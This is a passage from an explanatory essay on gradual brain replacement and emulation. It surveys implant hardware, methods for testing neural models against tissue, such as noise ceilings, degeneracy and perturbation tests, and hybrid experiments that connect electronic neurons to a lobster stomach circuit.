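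| Region | Tens of millions | A few milliseconds on fast routes, tens on slow ones | Easiest, where known tasks depend on the region | Loss of an ability, such as recognising faces |
| Hemisphere | About 200 million in the corpus callosum, plus links to the lower brain and spinal cord | As for a region, with more slow routes | Easy to see that something is wrong, hard to find out where | Catastrophic |

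The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is close to an ideal part to replace. By Moravec's count it has about 100 million light-detecting cells, but only a million fibres carry its output to the brain. Nearly all the signals travel one way, from the eye to the brain, and an experimenter can control the input by choosing what the eye sees. Few other parts are so convenient, since most areas of the cortex exchange signals with many others.

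Regions look like the best compromise, provided surgeons draw the boundaries where few fibres cross rather than cutting the brain into equal blocks. Hemispheres are mainly of interest for tests of consciousness, such as the one the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposed.

Moravec also suggested reaching both hemispheres through a single bundle of nerve fibers, the corpus callosum. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) describes how surgeons would expose the bundle and computer specialists would slide a fine comb into it and connect the comb to a computer. At first the computer would only relay and record the signals. Over the years it would build a model of the person's mind, begin to add its own messages, and take over as the brain failed.

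This method removes no tissue, but it also skips the tests, since nobody compares a component with the particular piece of brain it replaces. Anything that rarely crosses the callosum leaves little trace in the recordings, and Pohl and Moravec note that the callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or cerebellum. Sandberg and Bostrom don't count this kind of transfer as brain emulation.

### Today's implants and the brain's own cables

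Pohl and Moravec give their comb 100,000 teeth with 100,000 contacts each, or 10 billion in total. They estimate that the corpus callosum has half a billion fibres, though anatomists more often estimate about 200 million. The optic nerve has about a million fibres.

A June 2026 comparison by the website Live in the Future lists 1,024 electrodes for Neuralink's implant, 421 for Paradromics's, 96 for the Utah array that academic researchers use, and 16 for Synchron's, which sits inside a blood vessel. Precision Neuroscience has placed 4,096 electrodes on a human brain, a record according to PC Gamer, but its arrays are temporary. The table shows how many of each device it would take to provide one channel per fibre.

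| Device | Electrodes | Devices to match the optic nerve | Devices to match the corpus callosum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (temporary) | 4,096 | about 240 | about 49,000 |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | about 980 | about 195,000 |
| Paradromics | 421 | about 2,400 | about 475,000 |
| Utah array | 96 | about 10,400 | about 2.1 million |
| Synchron | 16 | 62,500 | 12.5 million |

Even these figures make the devices look better than they are, because an electrode does not correspond to a fibre. An electrode in the cortex may pick up several neurons or none, and one on the surface averages over many. The devices also mostly read signals, whereas a replacement has to write them too. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had implanted devices in more than 30 people by November 2026 and had just received permission for a pivotal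 trial, a later stage of testing. The implants are meant to let people with paralysis control digital devices, which requires far fewer connections than replacing a piece of brain.

Devices tested in animals have many more electrodes. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes BISC, a flexible chip 12 mm square that rests on the brain's surface. Its 65,536 electrodes cover an area of 6.8 by 7.4 mm, but it can record from at most 1,024 channels at once. It recorded reliably for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys. An earlier report, *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (2024), also lists 16,384 channels for stimulation, but the published animal experiments mainly tested recording.

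Moving the data may be the easier part. *An Event based Body Coupled Transdural Telemetry for Intracortical Brain Computer Interfaces* calculates that a thousand channels produce about 300 megabits per second if the implant transmits the full electrical trace. At that rate, a million optic nerve fibres would produce 300 gigabits per second. But a replacement may need only the spikes. If each fibre fires ten times a second and each spike carries a 20-bit label identifying its fibre, the total falls to 200 megabits per second.

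Heat is harder to avoid, and warming can permanently damage neurons. BISC uses just under 64 milliwatts for its 1,024 channels. At the same power per channel, a million channels would need about 60 watts, roughly three times what the whole brain uses. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* reports that scar tissue also forms around electrodes and weakens their signals over time. A connection that passes every test in its first month may therefore fail in its third year, even if the model behind it has no fault.

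Engineers are looking for alternatives to wires. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* considers scattering small wireless chips through the brain. Neuralink received a patent in November 2026 for laying lab-grown neurons on the cortex, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The neurons would grow into the brain, and the device would record from them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. Living cells might make far more contacts than any array of wires. But a replacement for a part of the brain has to restore that part's original connections, and these neurons would form new ones.

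### Nanoscale devices that observe and then take over

Koene (2006) describes a method without a surgeon, which involves infusing a living brain with vast numbers of nanoscale machines. These would either record the brain's structure and activity or take over the work of its neurons. Combining the two roles gives a version of Moravec's procedure for single cells. The devices around a neuron would record its inputs and outputs, fit a model and predict the cell's next spikes. Once the predictions were good enough, the devices would briefly block the cell's output and send their own instead. They would take over permanently and dismantle the cell only after that test.

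No such machine exists. The roadmap's version would use a trillion machines, about 12 per neuron, and a network that could carry 10¹⁸ bits per second, or about 12 million bits per second for each neuron. That seems ample for recording spikes but not much for replacement, because each machine would have to serve about 100 synapses, and the outgoing synapses of a single neuron may lie centimetres apart.

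Unlike replacement by hand, such machines, if they worked, would let doctors switch any group of neurons in or out without another operation, because the devices would already be in place. Doctors could test a region, then a different region that overlapped it, then 10,000 cells at random, and eventually the whole brain, before removing any cells. The patient could notice the replacement of a billion neurons, though never the replacement of just one. Mismatched states would still be a problem, and probably a bigger one for larger groups.

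Koene also explains why doctors couldn't use standard parts. He compares today's cochlear and retinal implants to a wooden leg that comes in only one length. Experience shapes the brain, and musicians' brains differ measurably from other people's, so a musician would probably be dissatisfied with a standard motor cortex.

### Running a module beside the brain first

Serruya proposes connecting a patient's brain to an external emulation before replacing any part of the brain. Implants would record from and stimulate neurons at many places, and the emulation would run in parallel, exchanging signals with the brain in real time. The emulation could be software, specialised chips or living tissue grown in a dish.

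Take a patient whose stroke has cut the link between the motor cortex, M1, and the neighbouring area for touch, S1. The simple remedy is to stimulate a neuron in S1 whenever one in M1 fires. Serruya's alternative is to send the signal through emulated counterparts of the two areas, M1′ and S1′, whose connection is intact:

M1 ↔ M1′ ↔ S1′ ↔ S1.

The detour lets the emulated areas process the signal on the way, as real ones would. Serruya also wants the emulation to follow the patient's state of arousal, so that it sleeps when the patient does.

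His requirements are modest for this field. He suggests recording at least 500 neurons and ideally 500,000. He also gives an estimate of 840, assuming that surgeons can reach two thirds of 180 cortical areas and allowing seven neurons for each of those. He would count spikes in windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds. This resolution may be enough for an assistant that works alongside the brain, but it would be far too coarse for replacing individual neurons, whose spikes last about a millisecond.

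To tune the system, clinicians would have the patient perform tasks that activate well-understood brain networks while the emulation adjusted its connections in response. Serruya would then look for "sentinel tasks", on which the patient's performance or experience changes only when the emulation is connected and working. Clinicians could use these tasks to compare designs and keep whichever helped most. He speculates that an emulation trained this way might eventually function by itself after clinicians disconnected it.

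This is much safer than Moravec's operation, and of the three methods it is the closest to what doctors can already do. But it tests something different, because Serruya wants to improve the patient's abilities and values digital emulations more for their flexibility than for how faithfully they copy a brain. One of his options would nudge the patient's connections towards the average for healthy people of the same age. That could be excellent medicine, but an emulation that raises someone's test scores this way may become less like the person they were.

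It's also hard to tell how much the module contributes while the tissue is healthy. Doctors would need to silence the tissue temporarily and see whether the patient could still perform the task. If a patient has already lost the tissue, doctors can see what the module contributes but can't compare it with the original tissue.

Serruya also warns about components derived from recordings. In one experiment, researchers connected a living piece of lamprey nervous system to a small robot, worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and could then replace the tissue with hardware. He says the equations might fit only the conditions in which the researchers recorded the tissue, and miss abilities it had never needed to use.

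## Testing a component before it is connected

Serruya's warning about the lamprey applies to any component derived from recordings. A model can match the data used to build it and still fail on other data. Builders therefore need to test a component on inputs they did not use to build it before anyone connects it to a brain. They can run these tests on a computer, using stored recordings or a live copy of the tissue's signals, so a failure harms no one.

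### Fitting a model to tissue

A modeller starts with equations that contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. The computer feeds the model the inputs that reached the tissue, compares the model's output with the recording from the tissue, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. A model with enough parameters can match almost any recording, including its random noise, so a close fit by itself is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

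Modellers guard against overfitting by splitting the data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and measure the chosen version's accuracy on a test set they have not used before. They need the third set because picking the best of 50 versions is a mild form of fitting to the validation set.

A model can be tested on the same kind of data it was trained on or on a new kind. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting activity across the brain of a larval zebrafish, does both. The fish saw nine kinds of visual display. For eight of them, the benchmark uses 70% of the recording for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. It uses the ninth only for testing, so models are not trained on that kind of display.

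The second kind of test matters more for a replacement part because, once connected, the part will receive signals from a brain doing things nobody recorded, and later from other components with small errors of their own.

### What to compare

There is no simple way to compare the activity of two large networks, so *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends a set of measures. Four of them matter most here.

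A cell's firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time. A cell that fires 20 spikes in two seconds has a rate of 10 spikes per second.

Two cells can both fire ten times a second on average, one at regular intervals and the other in bursts with long gaps, and they will affect their neighbours differently. A common measure of this spacing is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular firing, about 1 for random firing and usually higher for bursts.

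Correlations between cells show whether they tend to fire together. Suppose a third cell fires only when two others both fire within the same 5-millisecond window, and each of those fires ten times a second. If the two fire in step, the third cell also fires ten times a second. If they fire independently, the chance that both fire in a given window is 0.05 × 0.05, and the third cell fires once every two seconds. A model that got both firing rates right but lost the timing between them could therefore reduce the third cell's firing rate by a factor of 20.

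Finally, testers can change the input, or force some cells to fire or fall silent, and check whether the model responds the same way as the tissue.

A computer simulation can introduce errors of its own because it advances in small steps of time. Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Shorter steps reduce this false synchrony, but halving the step length typically doubles the computing required.

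Nobody has settled which of these measures a component must pass or what score it needs. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

### How close is close enough?

The formal definition of simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom sets two tolerances, ε₂ for the gap between the model's starting state and the tissue's, and ε₁ for the gap from then on. In a chaotic circuit no model can stay within ε₁ for long. If the gap doubles every D seconds, it reaches ε₁ after about

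t = D × log₂(ε₁/ε₂).

If a model's error doubles every 50 milliseconds, an initial error of one thousandth of the tolerance will exceed the tolerance within half a second. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would be very difficult, and would keep the model within tolerance for only another half second.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard only requires errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so the comparison becomes statistical. Testers present the same stimulus to the tissue many times, measure how much its responses vary, and check whether the model's responses would stand out among them.

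Testers should compare averages as well as single trials, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a cell's response varies by 10% from trial to trial and the model's is always 2% too strong. A single trial would not reveal the error, but the average of 100 trials is accurate to about 1%, so the error starts to show. It would also show up in any part of the brain that pools signals over many similar cells or over a long time.

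Noise also limits how high a model can score. Suppose that 60% of the variance in a neuron's response repeats when experimenters show the same film again, and the other 40% does not. A perfect model of the repeatable part would correlate with a single trial at only

√0.6 ≈ 0.77.

This limit, here 0.77, is called the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.62 reaches 80% of it. The model does less well when judged by the share of variance it explains, which is the square of the correlation. It explains 38% of the variance out of a possible 60%, or a little under two thirds. If the experimenters average ten trials before comparing, the ceiling rises to 0.97, so raw correlations from different laboratories can be hard to compare.

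"Noise" here means whatever doesn't repeat. Some of it is random, but some may be the tissue responding to things the experimenters didn't control, such as the animal's attention or a signal from another region. A replacement part would have to handle those signals properly, but a score relative to the noise ceiling doesn't penalise a model for ignoring them.

### Current scores: mouse cortex and a whole fish brain

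*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex, the best-known recent model of real mammalian tissue. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained the core of an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice, then froze the core and fitted only the outer parts of the network to each new mouse. These parts use the direction of the mouse's eyes to estimate what it sees, adjust for running and pupil size, and translate the core's output into the activity of individual neurons.

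On new natural videos, the twins of four new mice had a median score above 0.65 of the noise ceiling after training on less than 30 minutes of data from each animal. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour of data to reach that score. The twins also predicted responses to kinds of images that no part of the network had trained on. For drifting striped patches, their median score was above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of video data from each new mouse.

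These results are strong by the standards of the field, but the twin is still far from being able to replace tissue. The median score of 0.65 means that for half the neurons, the twin explains at most about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could explain. It also takes its input from a screen and a camera, whereas a replacement would have to read signals from the fibres that enter the tissue and send signals back. Its layers don't correspond to the cells and synapses of the cortex, so by the usual definition it is a simulation rather than an emulation. Because its core was trained on other mice, the twin may predict what is typical of mice where there is little data on the individual.

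*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used such twins to screen over a million images per neuron, which would be impossible in a living animal. It restricted the analysis to neurons that the twin predicted well, and still lists its reliance on predicted responses as the study's main limitation. Restricting the analysis this way is sensible in research, but the builder of a component can't leave out the neurons that the model gets wrong.

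Some mismatches between a model and the tissue arise because the two are measured differently. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used both a digital twin and the classical method to estimate the spot on the screen to which each neuron responds. The twin's estimates were closer to the centre. When the researchers applied the classical method to the twin's output, the positions closely matched those it gave for the real neurons. Whichever estimate is more accurate, testers should measure the model and the tissue in the same way.

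ZAPBench covers a much larger share of a much smaller brain. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 71,721 neurons for two hours in a six-day-old zebrafish whose head they held still. A model is given either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must forecast the next half minute for every neuron. Its score is the average absolute difference between the forecast and the recording.

The benchmark provides naive forecasts that any serious model should beat, but no noise ceiling. In one forecast, each neuron's predicted activity is its recent average. The trained models generally beat these forecasts but left room for improvement. The best model overall was a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. Models that worked on a separate activity trace for each neuron may have made too little use of the other neurons' activity.

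An average score over 71,721 neurons can hide large errors in a small group of them. If a model got 700 neurons completely wrong, the score would barely change, though the fish might be unable to turn left. Lueckmann and colleagues found that errors were unevenly spread across the brain. The recording also has only about one frame per second, and it tracks calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, rather than the spikes themselves. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a model gets the intervals between spikes right.

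The team has also imaged the same fish's brain at synaptic resolution and is tracing the wiring. Modellers may soon be able to test whether an individual vertebrate's connectome improves predictions of that animal's activity.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers compare a component with the tissue 3,000 times and find no mismatches. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A single mismatch would raise that bound to about 0.16%.

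Whether a 0.1% bound on the mismatch rate is good enough depends on how often the component has to produce a correct output. If it does so ten times a second, the bound still allows 864 mismatches a day. Lowering the bound to one mismatch a day would take about 2.6 million trials without a mismatch, or three days of continuous testing at the same rate.

The rule assumes independent trials, but successive moments in a brain are not independent. The two-hour zebrafish recording has 7,879 frames but only 246 separate half-minute windows. Even if the windows were independent and a model forecast all of them acceptably, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 1.2%.

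The rule also applies only to the kind of input that the testers used. Three thousand trials without a mismatch on photographs of faces don't show that the component can handle moving faces, and the same number in a waking patient doesn't show that it will work during sleep. The rule doesn't define a mismatch either. Testers have to set that threshold before they look at the results, or they will be tempted to put it just above the largest error they found.

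### Different circuits with the same output

Even if a component perfectly matches the part it will replace on every input tested, its internal settings could still be wrong, because different settings can produce nearly the same activity. This is called degeneracy, and the classic demonstration uses a small group of neurons that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

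The three neurons fired their bursts in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues then kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. They based these ranges on recordings from 99 real lobsters. The remaining 452,516 circuits still included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and the strength of six of the seven synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum. The seventh synapse exceeded a low value in only 0.1% of these circuits.

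Even a much closer match wasn't enough to identify a circuit's settings. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and looked for others that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and the strengths of most synapses in these groups still varied across the whole range.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to build a working part, since they don't have to get every synapse right, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to copy an individual. If a person's memories are stored in their synaptic strengths, two components could produce the same activity in every test so far and still hold different memories.

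The lobster study also shows that a standard based on a whole species can be too lenient. The normal range for the rhythm's period ran from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so a replacement could pass while running at half the speed of the circuit it was meant to replace. A staged transfer would need a baseline from the individual whose brain is being replaced.

Some settings matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports tests on 100 differently tuned models of the same circuit. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for emulation, because a wiring map shows the synapses much better than it shows those properties.

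One way to cope with degeneracy is to look for a range of parameter settings that fit instead of a single best one. In *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference*, Bittner, Palmigiano and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to generate the settings that give a circuit a chosen behaviour. This showed which combinations of parameters can vary without harming the behaviour and which disrupt it if they change slightly. Builders could use this to decide what to measure most carefully.

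### How far a wiring map narrows the choice

A connectome should rule out many of the alternatives, since it fixes which neurons connect. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how much it helps. They simulated "teacher" networks and gave each a "student" network with the same wiring, but not the same properties for individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the circuit behind an adult's sense of direction.

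A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance, but only when the wiring was known. The number of recordings needed depended not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of its activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons do. If the activity of 100,000 neurons is always some mixture of ten patterns, a modeller might need recordings from dozens of cells instead of tens of thousands. A modeller can also use the theory to choose which cells to record first.

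This result is very good news for emulation if it holds up in real tissue, where recording every cell isn't feasible. But a replacement part would have to do much better than "well above chance." The teachers were also artificial networks, so the students could start with the right general form of equation, whereas nobody has an equation guaranteed to describe a living neuron. A brain region may also use only ten patterns during an experiment but many more over a lifetime, so a short recording could make the task look easier than it is.

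Work on the fly's visual system suggests that wiring constrains some properties of cells much more than others. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, researchers gave a model the real wiring and random values for everything else. The model correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. To get both right, the researchers also had to train the model on a visual task.

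### Why perturbation tests are harder to pass

Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are always active at the same moments. A may drive B without receiving input from it, or each may drive the other. Recordings of normal activity may never show which is true. But if an experimenter silences B and A's activity doesn't change, A doesn't depend on B.

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested whether models that fit normal activity can also predict the effect of optogenetic perturbations. They first built two artificial circuits of 500 neurons, one with signals running only from area A to area B and the other with signals running both ways, and tuned them so that their normal activity was almost identical. They then fitted a standard neural network and a model with some built-in biological rules to each circuit. These rules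 included that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, and that inhibitory neurons reach only cells in their own area.

On normal activity not used to train either model, the standard network matched the original slightly better, so a test on that activity alone would have favored it. Sourmpis and colleagues then simulated optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch chosen types of neuron on or off, and compared how much the intervention changed the chance that the circuit would respond to a stimulus. The standard network's predictions were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, and the biological model's by 7.

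The pattern also held in living mice, though the difference was smaller. The team fitted both kinds of model to recordings of 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex, made while mice decided whether to lick a spout. The standard network again fitted normal activity better. When experimenters silenced one area at a time, the standard network's prediction of the change in licking was off by 21 points and the biological model's by 16. The biological model also underestimated how much three of the six areas mattered. An error of 16 points is still large, and it would be dangerous to connect a component that represented its neighbours' effects so inaccurately.

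Sourmpis and colleagues think that the biological rules helped because the light acted on particular cell types and the rules described how those types connect. Making the model neurons fire realistic spikes made little difference here, though it might matter for interventions that depend on precise timing. So a perturbation test is also specific to a kind of input, and passing with light is little evidence that a model would respond correctly to anaesthetics, fever or a blow to the head.

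Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and want researchers to perturb neurons systematically and map the effects. Gradual replacement is another reason to do this, because each new component perturbs everything connected to it. By the hundredth step, the tissue's inputs may differ from anything in the original recordings, and a model that only works under normal conditions could fail when much of the brain depends on it.

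The most efficient perturbation is one for which the remaining candidate parameter settings give different predictions. If 500 settings fit all the data so far, the builders can simulate a hundred possible perturbations on each, find the one that splits the settings most evenly, and try it on the tissue. In the ideal case, each test halves the number of candidates, so nine tests would leave only one. But real tests are noisy, and some settings may respond identically to every perturbation.

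### Tests where the answer is known

Sandberg and Bostrom propose two tests that check the inside of a model against the known settings of artificial tissue. Testers can rarely do this with real tissue, because nobody knows its true settings.

One approach uses a "gold standard", a model of a small piece of tissue at the highest achievable resolution. Researchers would remove details one at a time until the model's behaviour noticeably changed. This would directly test scale separation, the assumption that an emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail. Scale separation holds in lasers, where physicists can predict how the light builds up and fades without following each atom, but not in turbulent fluids, where small swirls affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge evidence that the brain is sometimes sensitive to small events, including an experiment in which stimulating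 individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions.

There may be no sharp boundary between necessary and unnecessary detail. Linssen and Koene describe detailed models that divide a single neuron into thousands of compartments. As modellers merge compartments to save computing time, the error rises gradually, with no obvious place to stop, and the number of compartments needed depends partly on which inputs they test. Comparing simplified models with a gold-standard model can also show that a detail is unnecessary only if the gold standard includes it. If the best model leaves out glial cells, simplifying it will not show whether they matter.

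Sandberg and Bostrom's second proposal is to make artificial datasets, which they call phantoms. They mention NETMORPH, a program that simulates how neurons grow and connect. Researchers can cut its virtual tissue into slices, give images of them to a reconstruction program, and compare the result with the network NETMORPH generated. They can repeat this with as many networks as they like, which would be too expensive with real brains.

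The Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit where Linssen and Koene work, has turned this idea into a public emulation challenge. Entrants receive simulated data from virtual tissue and try to rebuild a circuit that works like the hidden original.

Known-answer tests are the only ones here that can catch a component whose output is right but whose internal workings are wrong. They are good at exposing bad methods, since a method that can't recover a simple artificial circuit is unlikely to recover a real one. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because the people who design virtual tissue and the people who reconstruct it tend to share a theory of how neurons work. Anything missing from that theory will be missing from both the virtual tissue and the reconstruction.

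### Can anyone debug a model they don't understand?

Each of these tests can show that a component is wrong, but researchers disagree about how much they would need to understand to fix it.

Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulation needs little functional understanding. Builders must know what the parts are, how they connect and how each responds to signals, but they don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. If synchronised rhythms are important for thought, an accurate model of the neurons will produce them whether or not anyone knows what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders need some higher-level understanding to test their models and to know what data to collect.

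The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect this to work. Brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry the signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without copying most of the biology.

Steven Byrnes disagrees in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He argues that the builders of a simulation can't tell whether they have measured the right things until it reproduces the right behaviour. Until then, they have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Someone who knows what a circuit is for can work out which missing detail would matter, or work around it.

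His best example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin when a mother nurses. Every few minutes they fire together in a burst, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so it was unclear how they synchronised. Explaining this took another twenty years after early experiments had made the puzzle clear. In the model that finally reproduced the bursts, in 2008, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs. The behaviour is easy to describe and the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for, but reproducing it from a model of the parts still took that long.

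Byrnes also doubts that the parts are simpler than the whole. He suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of cell and synapse as kinds of circuit, which he puts at a few thousand at most. Neurons would be easier to study than circuits if the brain built its circuits from a few standard kinds of neuron.

Staged replacement weakens one part of this objection. Byrnes is mainly worried about builders who don't know what behaviour their model should produce. Builders who have the living tissue beside the component can see how it responds to any input they can supply, and they can go back and take new measurements. But the oxytocin researchers could do this too, and they still needed twenty years. They succeeded in the end, but their experience suggests that a project with hundreds of different regions to model could get stuck on any of them.

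One reader of Byrnes's post proposed avoiding the problem by training a neural network on huge amounts of data from a mouse until the network behaves like the mouse. The twin of mouse visual cortex is a step in this direction. Builders who use this approach don't have to understand the tissue, but debugging is probably harder, because when the network fails, it has no particular cell or synapse that they can compare with the real one.

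Understanding how a component works may matter most when choosing the tests. Another of Byrnes's examples concerns animals that learn to avoid a food when they feel sick a few hours after eating it. A new taste sets off two chemical processes in certain cortical neurons. Both start within half an hour, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A tester who assumed that neurons remember only the last few seconds would run thousands of short trials and approve a component that lacked these processes. To find the fault, the tester would have to give the component a new taste and wait several hours before checking how it responds to nausea.

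## Experiments that replaced part of a living nervous system

Researchers have been connecting artificial neurons to living ones since the early 1990s, usually to find out how a small circuit works. Some of their experiments resemble single steps of Moravec's operation, though none were intended to transfer a brain. In a few, the researchers disabled a living part and connected an artificial one in its place.

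Experimenters use the word "replace" loosely, so it matters what happened to the original tissue. A component replaces tissue if the experimenters have removed or silenced the original and the component does the original's job in the same circuit. It bypasses tissue if it carries signals around a missing part without doing what that part did. It only assists if the original still works. *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* makes a similar distinction. Connecting a device to tissue can teach researchers about the tissue, but only replacement tests the device as a model of the missing part.

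### How the dynamic clamp works

Most of the experiments on single cells use the dynamic clamp, in which a computer or an electronic circuit simulates a neuron connected to a living one. The experimenter inserts a fine glass electrode into the living neuron and measures the voltage across its membrane. The computer passes this voltage to the model neuron, calculates the current that a synapse from the model would send, injects that current into the living cell, and then measures the voltage again. This creates a hybrid circuit in which living and artificial neurons exchange signals in real time.

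The current depends on the living cell's voltage as well as on the model's activity:

I = g(t) × (E − V).

Here g(t) is the conductance, which measures how far the synapse is open, V is the cell's voltage, and E is the voltage the synapse pulls the cell towards. Suppose an inhibitory synapse has E = −80 millivolts and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens. If the cell is at −50 millivolts, the computer injects −0.3 nanoamps. At −70 it injects −0.1, and at −80 it injects nothing. A simpler device that always injected −0.3 nanoamps would keep pushing the cell below −80, which a real synapse of this kind can't do.

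An early version of the loop took 0.7 milliseconds per round, or about 1,400 rounds a second. Current software manages 20,000.

The technique is precise, but it needs an electrode inside each cell. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, call it the first fundamental step in joining artificial and living neurons, but consider it unsuitable for long experiments or large networks because of this requirement.

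### Electronic neurons in a lobster's stomach

The small stomach circuit that Prinz and colleagues simulated 20 million times is found in lobsters and crabs, and experimenters can remove it from the animal and keep it working in a dish. Its 14 or so neurons control a pump that moves shredded food out of the stomach. One of them, AB, bursts on its own and sets the pace together with two PD neurons. A single LP neuron and the PD neurons inhibit each other, so they fire in turn.

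In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1993), Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues added a computer model of the LP neuron to this circuit. They based the model on measurements from crabs and adjusted it until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living LP. Strengthening one of the model's internal currents showed that the model affected the living cells: the model fired more spikes per burst, the PD neurons started their next burst later, and the whole rhythm slowed down.

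But the living LP neuron stayed in place, so the PD cell received inhibition from both the original and the copy. By the definition above, the model assisted. Its output was in use, unlike in a shadow test, but the original was still driving the circuit, unlike in a substitution test.

*Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* (Pinto, Varona and colleagues, 2000) describes later work in which the same group replaced the LP neuron, a PD neuron or one of the PY neurons with a digital neuron that had three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel. The digital neuron accurately reproduced many aspects of the rhythm.

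The best-known replacement in this circuit used a much cruder part, an electronic neuron that solved just three equations. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, built it and connected it in both directions to a pair of PD neurons that had lost their AB partner. With the right kind and strength of connection, the mixed group produced the normal rhythm again. The circuit parts cost $7.50, according to the university's announcement (UCSD, 1999).

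The announcement also calls this the first time that artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network, but Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues had already combined them. It does describe a real replacement, because the experimenters removed crucial neurons, saw the rhythm fail, and saw it return when they connected the component.

It is less clear how good the component was. The three equations describe the overall shape of the cell's voltage and leave out most of what happens inside it, so by the strict definition this was a simulation. Szucs and colleagues also restored the rhythm whether the electronic neuron fired regularly or chaotically. Since the circuit can recover with such different replacements, its recovery is weak evidence that the component closely matched the lost cell. The experimenters compared the restored rhythm with the normal one and did not try to match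 the particular AB neuron they had removed.

Pinto and colleagues then built a version with a fourth equation, which represents a slow process inside the cell, such as the movement of calcium. They connected the device to a living PD neuron, leaving that neuron's links to AB and the other PD intact. Without a connection, the device and the cell fired independently. A positive electrical connection made their bursts coincide, though not their individual spikes, and a negative one made their bursts alternate. Pairs of electronic neurons and pairs of living ones had behaved in the same way. The match was in the timing of bursts, which may be enough for the stomach to work.

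Their experiments on pairs of identical electronic neurons also suggest how much can depend on the connection itself. Pinto and colleagues let the two neurons inhibit each other and gradually increased the strength:

| Strength of mutual inhibition | Behaviour of the pair |
|---|---|
| About 8 nanosiemens | Chaotic, firing in turn |
| About 20 | Regular |
| 25 to 50 | Chaotic |
| 50 to 150 | Regular |
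| Above 150 | Chaotic, with long bursts |

A difference of 5 nanosiemens in connection strength could thus be the difference between a regular rhythm and an irregular one, even with the same neurons. Even a perfect replacement part could disrupt the circuit if it were connected slightly too strongly.

In 1999 the UCSD team planned to replace the circuit's other neurons one by one. This would be a small-scale staged transfer, with a rhythm to measure after every step. The team's next paper, by Pinto and colleagues, added a better electronic neuron but left the living ones in place. Replacing every neuron in this circuit in sequence still looks like one of the most useful experiments anyone could do, because errors that are harmless in one replacement might add up over 14.

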